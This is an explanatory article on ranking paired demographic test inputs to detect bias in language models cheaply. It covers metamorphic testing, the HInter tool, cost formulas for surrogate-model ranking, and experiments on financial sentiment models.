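# Prioritising test inputs for bias detection in large language models

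## How language models are tested for bias with paired inputs

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue, answer or classify what a user writes. Organisations use these models to sort reviews, rank job applicants and assess loan requests. A model that treats people differently in these decisions because of their race or gender can disadvantage many of them at once. Testers look for this bias by running the model on two versions of the same text that differ only in a demographic detail. There can be millions of possible versions, most of which reveal no bias, and each run takes time or costs money. Prioritisation means scoring the inputs beforehand so that testers can start with those most likely to expose bias.

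### Why testers compare answers

An ordinary software test compares an output with a known right answer. Fairness tests have no such answer, since nobody can look up the correct score for a job application. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. One way round it is metamorphic testing, which checks a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a stated way. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced this method through 93 studies that involve language models in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. In *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025) give the example of a program that computes cosines. A tester who does not know the cosine of 1.3 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1.3 and 2π − 1.3, because cos(x) and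 cos(2π − x) must be equal.

The usual relation for testing bias is f(x) = f(x′), where f is the model, x is a text and x′ is a copy with only a demographic detail changed. The text and its copy form an original-mutant pair. The pair is bias-revealing if the model gives the two texts different labels. The tester then knows that the detail affected the label, but not which label was wrong.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trace the idea behind paired inputs to a 2017 definition by Kusner and colleagues, under which a model is counterfactually fair if its output would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Applying that definition requires a causal model of the data. Work on text used a simpler test. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) measured how much a classifier's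 output changes when one identity term replaces another. Swapping the term changes how the text describes a person, but not the other things about them that might have been different had they belonged to another group.

Sometimes the two prompts in a pair should get different answers. Advice on cancer screening, for example, should take account of the patient's sex. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the demographic detail matters to a correct response. They also point out that two free-text replies can give the same advice in different words, which makes them hard to compare automatically. Much bias testing avoids this difficulty by using classification tasks, where the model picks a label from a fixed list.

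The model assigns each possible label a class probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. It first computes a raw score z_i for each label i. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing e^(z_i) by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j. The model outputs the label with the highest probability. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities. If a model rates a review 0.56 negative and 0.44 positive, the margin is 0.12, and a substitution that moves slightly more than 0.06 from negative to positive changes the output to positive.

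### How HInter builds and checks its pairs

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes HInter, a tool that generates such pairs from any existing dataset. It covers three attributes: race, gender and "body", a group of terms for physical appearance and disability.

HInter starts from a dictionary of word pairs such as "man" and "woman". Souani and colleagues extracted the dictionary from a corpus of 150,000 annotated social media posts, and it contains 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for body. HInter searches each text for these words and replaces a match with its partner, which produces a mutant with a single change. To make a double change, it replaces two words that belong to different attributes, such as race and gender.

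Many of these substitutions produce ungrammatical sentences, so HInter then checks the grammar. It splits the original and the mutant into sentences, checks that both have the same number, and computes a dependency tree (a map of which word depends on which, and in what role) for each sentence. It then compares the parts of speech and grammatical roles in order. It allows as many mismatches as the difference in length, so "disabled man" can replace "man". A mismatch between the possessive "his" and the object pronoun "him" is enough for HInter to reject the mutant.

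Finally, HInter runs the model on the original and the surviving mutants and compares the outputs. A changed label shows atomic bias if one attribute was substituted, and intersectional bias if two were substituted at once, even if one of the two substitutions would have been enough. Intersectional bias is hidden when neither substitution alone changes the label. To establish that, the tester needs four runs of the model: on the original, each single mutant and the double mutant.

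In one published example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, labelled a film review negative. The review mentions a special heaven for people who make the world laugh, and says that British moviegoers will recognise a certain comedian. The label stayed negative when only "Pakistani" replaced "British" or only "trans women" replaced "people", but it changed to positive when both replacements were made. The label therefore depended on the demographic words. The example does not show that anybody was worse off, because the label became more favourable and concerned a film.

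A second example is less convincing. It includes a change from "cute" to "manly" in a sentence that praises a cartoon as funny and cute. The mutant passes the grammar check because both words are adjectives, but "manly" is not obviously praise, so the sentiment label may reasonably change.

A hidden case also does not prove that the model responds to the combination itself. Suppose a model rates a review 0.56 negative, and each of two substitutions lowers the score by 0.04. Either one alone leaves it at 0.52, so the label stays negative. Together they lower it to 0.48 and the label flips, even though the two effects have only added up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to intersectional audits generally in *LLM GerryMandering*, and list HInter among the methods that lack an additive baseline. They tested a common rule that calls a combination intersectional if it lies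 further from the average than either attribute does alone. The rule still flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups in synthetic data built to contain no interaction.

### What HInter found

The experiments covered 18 models. Two were general-purpose, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. The other 16 were versions of four smaller models, each fine-tuned for one of four legal tasks. Of the inputs with two substitutions, 14.61% changed the model's output, and about a sixth of those cases were hidden. The corresponding figure for single substitutions was 9.33%. The results of Souani and colleagues for double substitutions vary a good deal by dataset:

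| Dataset | Task | Possible labels | Inputs exposing intersectional bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURLEX | Topics of EU legislation | 100, several at once | 21.66% |
| ECtHR | Human rights articles violated | 11, several at once | 11.37% |
| SCOTUS | Issue area of US Supreme Court opinions | 14 | 10.60% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 5.43% |
| LEDGAR | Theme of contract provisions | 100 | 4.58% |

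Much of the change in output measured on EURLEX may be ordinary instability rather than bias. A model may assign several of 100 topics to a document, and any difference between the two outputs counts as bias. GPT-3.5 changed its output on 91% of these inputs, the highest rate, and Llama 2 on almost 90%. Both also did the task poorly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100%) of about 31% and 21%. On film reviews, which both models classified well, the rates of change were 7.12% and 3.52%.

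These models are now several generations old. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 instruction-tuned models on decisions in ten domains and found that a demographic change flipped the verdict in 2.2% of cases on average, so about 98 of every 100 pairs showed no change in verdict. The tasks differ from HInter's, so comparing the two figures does not establish a trend.

Making the pairs also takes a lot of computing time. HInter's grammar check rejected 129 million of 132 million candidate mutants. Souani and colleagues ran the rejected mutants through the fine-tuned models as well, and found that they produced about 7.6 million of the 8.4 million label changes. Without the check, about nine in ten reported bias cases would have involved sentences whose grammar had changed. The check took more computing time than any other part of the experiments. Ranking the finished pairs saves model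 runs but does not reduce the time needed to make them.

### Why the number of pairs multiplies

If a text mentions k attributes and attribute i has v_i possible replacements, there are v_1 + … + v_k single-change mutants. The number of double-change mutants is the sum of v_i × v_j over every pair of attributes. If one or more attributes may change at once, the total number of mutants is (1 + v_1) × … × (1 + v_k) − 1.

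Even a short list of attributes can produce many pairs. In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) list eight attributes, among them religion, occupation and marital status, with three to five values each. A text that named one value of every attribute would allow 27 changes to one attribute, 317 changes to two, and 119,999 changes in total. A thousand such texts would yield about 120 million pairs. Souani and colleagues stopped at two attributes to limit computation. Rahul and colleagues used six attributes and still had 738 pairs of values to test after leaving out those with fewer than 50 cases. In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) used HInter to turn 16,969 financial sentences into 125,161 pairs.

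GenFair, a newer generator, fills in 15 templates to make 3,000 sentences, then expands these to 37,000 by swapping, negating and intensifying attributes and by moving them to extremes, such as from old to young. Srinivasan and Abdel evaluated the first 7,000 by comparing the tone of two free-text replies. They report a fault detection rate of 0.73 for GPT-4, against 0.54 for a plain template method. This rate cannot be compared with HInter's 14.61%, which is based on labels rather than tone. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that scores how similar two replies are in meaning and counts the test as failed if the score is below a set threshold. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a language model to insert further attribute terms into the prompts of existing benchmarks.

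### Finding biased cases and estimating their rate

A tester limited to a fixed number of pairs or model runs may want either to find as many biased cases as possible, to study or repair them, or to estimate how common or how large the bias is. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) uses the older software terms for this distinction: debug testing looks for faults, and operational testing estimates how often a program will fail in actual use.

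Finding biased cases and estimating how common they are call for different test inputs. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) explain in *Operation is the hardest teacher* that, for neural networks in general, a test set built to expose failures does not represent normal operation, while a representative set contains few failures. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pairs reveal bias, a rate of 2%. A random sample of 500 pairs will contain about ten of them and give a rough estimate of the rate that is correct on average. A good ranking might put 100 of them among its first 500 pairs. The tester would then have half of all the biased cases, but the rate in the sample would be 20%, ten times the true rate. Guerriero and colleagues show that a sampling plan can serve both aims if the selection is partly random and the estimate corrects for the uneven selection.

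HInter's 14.61% relates to the first aim. It is a share of the inputs that the dictionary and grammar check happened to produce, and texts with many replaceable words count for more. It does not measure how often users of these models would get a biased answer.

### Individual comparisons and gaps between groups

The share of pairs that reveal bias does not show whether one group does worse than another, even if the estimate is correct. For example, a model might assess pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If a is the share of pairs in which it approves only the man's version and b the share in which it approves only the woman's, the flip rate is a + b and the gap in approval rates is a − b. Six flips in each direction per hundred pairs give a flip rate of 12% and no gap, whereas three flips per hundred, all against women, give a flip rate of 3% and a gap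 of 3 percentage points.

Studies of housing discrimination have used a similar method, sending matched pairs of human testers to landlords. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) distinguishes a gross measure, the share of tests in which only the white tester was treated favourably, from a net measure, which subtracts the share in which only the minority tester was. Audits of language models now make similar distinctions. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), on emergency-room triage, reports the flip rate and the ratio of flips that understate the urgency of the female patient's case to those that understate the male's. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) reports flip rates and differences in how often a model labels statements false for male and female speakers. *RupeeBias* (2026), on economic guidance in India, measures the percentage gap between two recommended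 amounts and separately checks whether the same groups are consistently favoured.

Measures of how widely scores vary across groups can disagree with measures of whether the differences are consistent. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. In two combinations of model and setting, scores varied widely across six demographic groups but in no consistent order. In four hiring combinations, the spread was no wider than noise would produce, but scores shifted slightly and consistently in one direction, and names suggesting white men scored lowest.

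Parziale and colleagues favour pairwise checks for language models, arguing that replies vary too much with context to give stable group statistics. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) used both pairwise and group measures, because a perturbed text still derives from one group's data. Improving one measure can worsen the other. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), a training penalty brought the difference in a classifier's output between swapped texts close to zero. The penalty narrowed the gap between groups in how reliably the classifier passed harmless comments, but widened the gap in how reliably it caught toxic ones.

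## Calculating when ranking the inputs saves money

To check every pair in a pool, a tester runs the target model (the model under test) once on each original and once on each mutant. In a ranked test, the tester first runs a cheaper surrogate model on the same texts, uses its outputs to score the pairs, and then runs the target only on the highest-scoring pairs. Ranking saves money only if the surrogate calls cost less than the target calls they replace.

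### The cost of a ranked test

Let M be the number of originals and N the number of mutants, which is also the number of pairs. If one call to the target costs c_T, the full test costs

(M + N) × c_T.

Now suppose that the tester has a budget for a share b of the pairs, and that one call to the surrogate costs c_S. The ranked test costs

(M + N) × c_S + (bN + M_b) × c_T,

where M_b is the number of originals with at least one mutant among the chosen pairs. The target runs once on each of these originals, however many of its mutants the tester has chosen.

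If the chosen pairs involve every original, M_b equals M. The calls on the originals then appear in both totals and cancel out, so the ranked test is cheaper as long as

(M + N) × c_S < (1 − b)N × c_T.

Ranking saves money only if running the surrogate on every input costs less than running the target on the mutants the tester leaves out. The break-even point is c_S / c_T = (1 − b)N / (M + N).

Hadj Kacem and colleagues provide a realistic example. One of their targets was FinMA, a financial language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). One of their surrogates was DistilRoBERTa, which has 82 million. Their pool contained 16,969 originals and 125,161 mutants. If the cost of a call is proportional to the number of parameters, a surrogate call costs 1.17% as much as a target call. A ranked test of 20% of the pairs then has these costs:

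| Item | Calls | Cost, in target calls | Share of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate on all texts | 142,130 | 1,665 | 1.2% |
| Target on a fifth of the mutants | 25,032 | 25,032 | 17.6% |
| Target on all originals | 16,969 | 16,969 | 11.9% |
| Total | | 43,666 | 30.7% |

Testing a fifth of the pairs therefore costs about 31% of the full test, not 20%. Most of the difference comes from the originals. If the chosen pairs covered all the mutants of only a fifth of the originals, the total would fall to about 21%. If each original had the average of 7.4 mutants and the pairs were chosen at random, they would involve about 81% of the originals and the total would be 28%. Looking for hidden bias costs more because it also requires target calls on the single mutants.

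At this budget, the surrogate could cost up to 70% as much as the target and the ranked test would still be cheaper than the full one. That is a low bar, since the tester could also save money by testing a random fifth of the pairs with no surrogate at all. The money spent on the surrogate would pay for target calls on 1,665 more mutants, so a random test of 21.3% of the pairs costs the same as a ranked test of 20%. On average, the random test finds 21.3% of the bias-revealing pairs. The ranking is worth paying for only if its recall at that budget, meaning the share of all bias-revealing pairs that it finds, is higher. In general, the recall must exceed

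b + (c_S / c_T) × (M + N) / N.

Hadj Kacem and colleagues report that, at a 20% budget, recall was 73% for FinMA but no better than with random order for FinGPT, their other large target.

A larger surrogate needs much higher recall to save money. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a surrogate with 7 billion parameters to choose test inputs for a target with 70 billion. In the pool above, a surrogate a tenth the size of the target would cost as much as testing another 11.4% of the pairs, so its recall at a 20% budget would have to exceed 31.4%.

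### How closely cost follows model size

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of parameters as roughly proportional to the computation needed to run a model. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) measured electricity use while models sorted public comments on a German nuclear waste site into 14 categories. A model with 72 billion parameters used seven times as much energy as one with 7 billion, although it was about ten times as large.

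Prices lead to a similar result. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, measured what a million classifications cost in January 2026. DistilBERT, a small model like DistilRoBERTa, cost $5.19 on short film-review sentences and $12.44 on full reviews. GPT-4o cost $192 and $843 on the same tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $327 and $1,175. The small model cost 1.1% to 2.7% as much as the large ones. Even at 2.7%, the ranked test in the example would cost 32% of the full test instead of 31%.

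Testers who run both models on their own hardware can measure the ratio directly. Zschache and Hartwig found that, for a given number of graphics processors, energy use rises almost linearly with running time, so timing a few hundred calls to each model should be enough. Testers should use the actual prompts, because a surrogate that needs worked examples in its prompt has more text to process on every call.

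### What the features cost

A number that a tester computes from a model's outputs or internal activations and uses to rank inputs is a model-derived feature. One example is the prediction shift, the distance between a model's class probabilities on the original and on the mutant. The same kind of number can be cheap or useless for saving calls, depending on which model has to produce it:

| Feature | Calls needed before ranking | Cost in the example, as a share of the full test |
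|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction shift | Surrogate on all originals and mutants | 1.2% |
| Stored results from an earlier version of the target | None, if the pairs are the same | 0% |
| Target's margin on the original | Target on all originals | 11.9%, which also counts towards the test |
| Target's own prediction shift | Target on all originals and mutants | 100% |

The surrogate's scores do not depend on the target, so a tester can compute them once and reuse them for several targets or for every new release of one target. Berrada and colleagues make a similar saving by fixing their surrogate at the start instead of retraining it as results come in, so it runs only once on each input.

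Stored results cost nothing extra, but only if someone kept the answer for each pair. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that most evaluations are published as a single score, so the next team has to pay for the same runs again. The same test may have to be run on many versions. Pythia, a set of 16 models for research on training, came with 154 saved versions of each model, or 2,464 in all. Stored results also go out of date. After a ranked test of a new version, the tester has new answers only for the chosen pairs, so a bias that appears in the low-ranked pairs can go unnoticed through several releases.

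Using the target's margin on the original costs more up front but adds little to the total cost, because the tester needs the target's label on an original to judge any of its mutants, and the same call can supply the margin. In the example, ranking by margin and testing 20% of the pairs would cost 29.6% of the full test, slightly less than using a surrogate. The margin's weakness is that all mutants of an original get the same score, whatever the substitution. It also requires class probabilities, and Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial services typically return only an answer, or likelihood figures that are not comparable between providers.

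Ranking inputs by the target's own prediction shift saves no calls, because the tester has to run the target on both texts to calculate it, and by then both labels are known. The tester can still use the shift to decide which changed labels a person should examine first.

### Why much earlier research had a different aim

Much of the research on prioritising tests set out to save human labelling, which makes the target's own outputs far more useful. In an ordinary accuracy test, somebody has to establish the right answer for each input. If that costs c_L per input, running the model on N inputs and labelling a share b of them costs

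N × c_T + bN × c_L.

When a label costs much more than a model call, the first term hardly matters. The tester can run the model on every input, find those on which it was least certain, and send them to an expert. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared selection methods on 17 models that classify computer code. They describe labelling as a primary concern in this field, and give the example of a security analyst who must check whether a piece of code is vulnerable. All seven features they tested come from the outputs or internal activations of the model under test.

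In a bias test on pairs, a program compares the two labels, so c_L is close to zero. Only the cost of the calls remains, and ranking by a feature that requires running the target on every text cannot reduce it. A method that performs well in the labelling literature may therefore save nothing here. People may still need to review the changed labels after the calls, as with the substitution of "manly" for "cute".

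Berrada and colleagues studied active testing, a method of choosing which inputs to label so as to estimate a model's average error from few labels. The standard version runs the target model on the whole pool of inputs. They found that a 7-billion-parameter surrogate's uncertainty alone could guide the choice well for a 70-billion-parameter target, so the target had to run only on the selected inputs. They also tested the case in which every label already exists and calls to the target are the main expense. Choosing inputs with the surrogate then gave more accurate estimates than random choice on three of four datasets and about equally accurate ones on the fourth. These results concern average error, not bias, but they show that selection can work without first running the target on every input.

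Other researchers have cut the number of calls by much larger factors when ranking models. According to Hugging Face, one group reduced the computation for a large set of benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the ranking. A few well-chosen questions can show which of two models is better, but a tester who wants to find individual biased cases has to run the model on each of them.

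### What large models cost to test in 2026

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those in the prompt. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification, costs one-eightieth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2 and the small GPT-6 Luna at the same prices as Haiku 5.5.

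The table below applies Anthropic's prices to the pool of 142,130 texts, with Fable 5.2 as the target and Haiku 5.5 as the surrogate. It assumes 200-token prompts, five-token labels, a surrogate that answers without reasoning, and a ranked test that covers 20% of the pairs and all the originals.

| Target's output | Full test | Ranked test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | $256 | $79 | $177 |
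| 200 tokens of reasoning, then the label | $1,393 | $415 | $978 |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then the label | $5,940 | $1,760 | $4,180 |
| The same, with eight runs per text | $47,500 | $14,000 | $33,500 |

The percentage saved is about the same in every row, but the amount grows from the price of a meal for a few people to a substantial research expense. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the tester pays for those tokens too. In Zschache and Hartwig's tests, such models sometimes wrote 50 to 200 extra tokens, even for a simple classification. The figure of 1,000 is an illustration for harder decisions.

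Repeated runs help to tell bias from ordinary instability in a model's answers, but they multiply the cost of each input the tester chooses. Hugging Face describes an evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks, with the models acting as agents that carry out tasks in many steps. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, so running the evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000.

Agents cost an average of $1.84 per run, about a thousand times as much as the label-only calls in the table. At that price, an agent-based bias test on the same pool would cost about $262,000 for the full version and about $77,000 for the ranked version, without repeating any runs. Actual prices vary widely, since the cost of one benchmark run in that evaluation differed by four orders of magnitude between tasks.

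Models with the same list prices can cost different amounts to test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). The two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's main index, but GPT-6 Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1. Testers should therefore calculate c_T from a trial run on their own prompts.

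Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning. Ranking is therefore saving less money over time for testers of models of a fixed ability, and more for those who always test the newest models.

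### When a full test is the better choice

For a model that returns only a label, a full test is often cheap enough to make ranking unnecessary. At the costs Valdes Gonzalez measured, all 142,130 calls would have cost $27 to $120 with GPT-4o and $46 to $167 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on text length. Unlike a ranked test, a full test also gives the exact share of pairs in the pool that reveal bias.

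The formula leaves out the cost of setting up a ranking, which includes finding or training a surrogate, checking that its scores predict the target's behaviour, and writing the code. If this work costs F and each test saves S, the tester recovers the money after F/S tests. A setup cost of $1,000 would take six tests to recover at a saving of $177 per test, but only one at $4,180. An organisation that runs a single audit of a model with short answers would lose money, while one that tests every new release might recover the cost within months.

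Ranking also saves little money when the pool is small. A set of 2,500 pairs with one mutant per original needs 5,000 calls, which cost $9 at the label-only rate above, or $209 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Each original serves only one pair, so testing 20% of the pairs costs little more than 20% of the full test, but the full test is already inexpensive.

Discounts further reduce the money that ranking saves. Anthropic charges half price for batches, large sets of requests that it processes when it has capacity, and OpenAI also has half-price rates. A tester can submit a ranked list as a batch too, so the discount halves the dollars saved but leaves the percentage unchanged. An audit that chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones cannot go into a single batch and may have to be run at full price.

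Caching lets the provider reuse its processing of earlier text, which reduces the cost of full tests in particular. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic normally charges $8 per million input tokens, but only $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache. Storing tokens in the cache costs somewhat more than the normal rate. Mutants of the same long document are identical up to the first changed word. If that word comes late, each further mutant adds little to the input cost, so skipping mutants saves less than the formula suggests. Caching does not reduce the cost of output, which makes up most of the bill for models that reason at length.

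When repeated runs are the main expense, a tester can also run every text once and repeat only the pairs whose labels differ. Suppose the labels differ in 6% of the example's pairs, about the rate Hadj Kacem and colleagues found in FinGPT for single changes. Running both texts in each of those pairs seven more times would bring the total to at most 247,000 calls, compared with 1.14 million for running everything eight times and about 336,000 for the ranked test with eight runs per text. This method is therefore cheaper than the ranking and covers every pair, but it misses pairs in which the demographic detail changes the label only some of the time.

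## Experiments that rank inputs by a smaller model's prediction shifts

A tester can measure a ranking's recall only by experiment. Hadj Kacem and colleagues did this by using small financial models to rank test pairs for two large ones.

### Five models and 125,161 pairs

All five models in the experiment label financial text as positive, neutral or negative. The targets, FinMA and FinGPT, are generative models, which answer by writing text. Each has 7 billion parameters and derives from Llama 2, so both are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The surrogates are classifiers, which output a probability for each label directly. They are FinBERT, with 110 million parameters, and two general language models adapted to financial news, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa.

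The 16,969 original sentences come from FinSen, a collection that spans 15 years of financial news, and run from 42 to 186 words. Some of the substitutions that HInter made to produce the 125,161 pairs change more than a demographic detail. Replacing "CEO" with "Assistant" counts as a change of gender, for example, but it also gives the speaker a different job. Hadj Kacem and colleagues treat every changed label as bias, and found these rates:

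| Model | Label changes, one attribute | Label changes, two attributes | Hidden share of the two-attribute cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA | 3.99% | 3.23% | 4.05% |
| FinGPT | 6.05% | 5.97% | 31.29% |
| FinBERT | 0.58% | 0.75% | 30.34% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.60% | 0.75% | 29.95% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.60% | 0.75% | 29.95% |

A tester who picks pairs at random will therefore find that 94 to 99 of every 100 reveal nothing. The classifiers changed their labels least often, and Hadj Kacem and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer small classifiers to large generative models. The rates alone do not support that advice, because a model that called every sentence neutral would never change a label.

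### Reading class probabilities from a generative model

Ranking by prediction shifts requires a probability for each label, but a generative model produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Its answer may also begin with a space, a capital letter or an unrelated word.

Hadj Kacem and colleagues gave both generative models a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a statement and names the three permitted answers. They blocked every token that could not begin one of those answers, found where the label appeared in the output, and took the raw scores there. Several tokens can stand for the same label, such as "negative" and "Negative". They combined the scores z_1, z_2, … of such tokens using log-sum-exp, log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …), which is equivalent to adding the tokens' probabilities. They then applied softmax to the three combined scores to get the class probabilities.

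Suppose "negative" scores 2.0, "Negative" 1.0, "neutral" 2.1 and "positive" 0.5. The two negative variants combine to log(e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 2.31. Softmax then gives 51% negative, 41% neutral and 8% positive, but the most likely token is still "neutral". Hadj Kacem and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token, so in a case as close as this the written label can differ from the one with the highest combined probability.

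Greedy decoding gives the same answer on repeated runs, so random sampling cannot explain the label changes. However, the blocking forces the model to output a label when it might otherwise have written something else, and it makes the three label probabilities add up to 1 even if the model originally gave all three labels little probability.

### Jensen-Shannon distance

The main measure of a prediction shift in the experiment is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let P be the class probabilities on the original, Q those on the mutant, and M = (P + Q)/2 their average. For each of the two, one first computes how far it lies from the average:

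D(P‖M) = Σ p_i × log₂(p_i / m_i), and likewise D(Q‖M).

The distance is the square root of the mean of the two results:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)).

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two texts have no possible label in common. It is the same in both directions, and comparing each set with the average avoids dividing by zero when one probability is zero. Here is the calculation for a sentence that a model rates 70% positive before the substitution and 50% positive afterwards:

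| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, P | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mutant, Q | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Average, M | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| p × log₂(p/m) | 0.1557 | −0.0644 | −0.0585 | 0.0328 |
| q × log₂(q/m) | −0.1315 | 0.0789 | 0.0830 | 0.0304 |

The mean of 0.0328 and 0.0304 is 0.0316, and its square root is 0.178. The label stays positive despite this fairly large shift. A move from (0.48, 0.46, 0.06) to (0.46, 0.48, 0.06) changes the label from positive to neutral, although the distance is only 0.018. The size of a surrogate's shift therefore provides information that its labels do not, but it does not determine whether the label changes.

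The experiment also used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities, which is 1 when they are identical. In the table's example it is 0.949. The two measures can rank shifts differently. If a model moves two percentage points from one label to another, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.090 when the first label starts at 99.9% and 0.017 when it starts at 50%. Cosine similarity is 0.9998 in the first case and 0.9992 in the second, so by that measure the second shift is larger. Jensen-Shannon distance therefore favours pairs on which the surrogate was nearly certain, while cosine similarity favours those on which it was undecided. Hadj Kacem and colleagues report similar trends with both.

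### Four orderings and two limits

For each of the six combinations of a classifier and a generative model, Hadj Kacem and colleagues compared four ways of ordering the pairs:

- at random
- by decreasing Jensen-Shannon distance between the classifier's two sets of probabilities
- by increasing cosine similarity between them
- with the pairs on which the classifier changed its label at the front

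They repeated each comparison 100 times and recorded the recall as the budget grew.

If the budget covers a share b of the pairs, a random order has an average recall of b. A perfect order puts every bias-revealing pair first, so if a share r of all pairs reveals bias, its recall is b/r until it reaches 100%. For FinMA, r is 3% to 4%. A perfect order would thus find everything in the first 4% of the list, and about a quarter to a third of it in the first 1%. These were the results when DistilRoBERTa's Jensen-Shannon distances set the order:

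| Share of pairs tested | Random order | FinMA, ranked | FinGPT, ranked | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 73.01% | below random | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 89.64% | about 34% | 100% |

### The gain for FinMA

Random testing would need 73% of the pairs to match what the ranking found in 20%. The ranking closed about two-thirds of the gap between random and perfect order at the lower budget, and about five-sixths at the higher one. Its recall was also well above the break-even level of 21.3%.

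Most of the gain came from the first fifth of the list. At the 3.23% rate for two-attribute changes, about 12% of the pairs in that fifth would reveal bias. The share falls to about 2.7% in the second fifth, slightly less than in an unsorted pool, and to about 0.6% in the rest. A tester with more financial sentences available would do better to make a new pool and test its top fifth than to continue down the old list.

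The ranking worked because FinMA's bias-revealing pairs also moved the classifiers' probabilities more than other pairs did. With two attributes changed, the median distance was about 0.031 on the bias-revealing pairs and 0.003 on the others. With one attribute changed, it was 0.023 and 0.002. These shifts are small. For a label rated at 90%, a distance of 0.031 corresponds to a change of roughly two percentage points, and 0.003 to about a fifth of a point. Testers who reuse a surrogate's probabilities need to store them to at least four decimal places, because rounding to whole percentages would erase much of the difference between the two groups.

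Hadj Kacem and colleagues summarise the difference with the Vargha-Delaney effect size, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bias-revealing pair has a larger shift than a randomly chosen non-revealing pair, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no relation. All three classifiers scored 0.88 for single changes and 0.85 for double changes. When pairs are sorted by a classifier's shifts, an average of 12% to 15% of the non-revealing pairs therefore rank ahead of a bias-revealing pair. FinMA's own shifts reached 0.99, but ranking by them saves no calls to FinMA.

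Testing the pairs on which DistilRoBERTa had changed its label first helped much less. Fewer than a thousand pairs move to the front this way, and few of them revealed bias in FinMA. The opposite was true among the classifiers, where using one to rank pairs for another exposed more than 95% of the biased pairs within the first 20%. However, the classifiers cost about the same to run, so this saves money only if the first one's results already exist.

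### How much of the gain comes from the kind of change

Hadj Kacem and colleagues compared their rankings only with random order. Readers can use their published counts to work out how a much simpler rule would have performed.

They list 22,972 pairs for body, 105,962 for gender and 121,490 for race. These add up to 250,424, almost exactly twice the overall total of 125,161, most likely because all or nearly all of the pairs change two attributes and count once under each. This is consistent with HInter's algorithm, as published by Souani and colleagues, which creates both single-change mutants in the process of making each double-change one. It is also consistent with the bias rates. Averaging the rates for the three attributes, weighted by these counts, reproduces nine of the ten overall rates to within 0.01 percentage points. The exception is FinMA's rate for single changes, which comes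 out at 3.60% instead of the published 3.99%.

On this reading, one can solve for the number of pairs of each kind and for the share on which each model changed its label:

| Attributes changed | Pairs | FinMA | FinGPT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | about 102,200 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Body and race | about 19,300 | 8.7% | 2.8% | almost none |
| Gender and body | about 3,700 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 10.3% |

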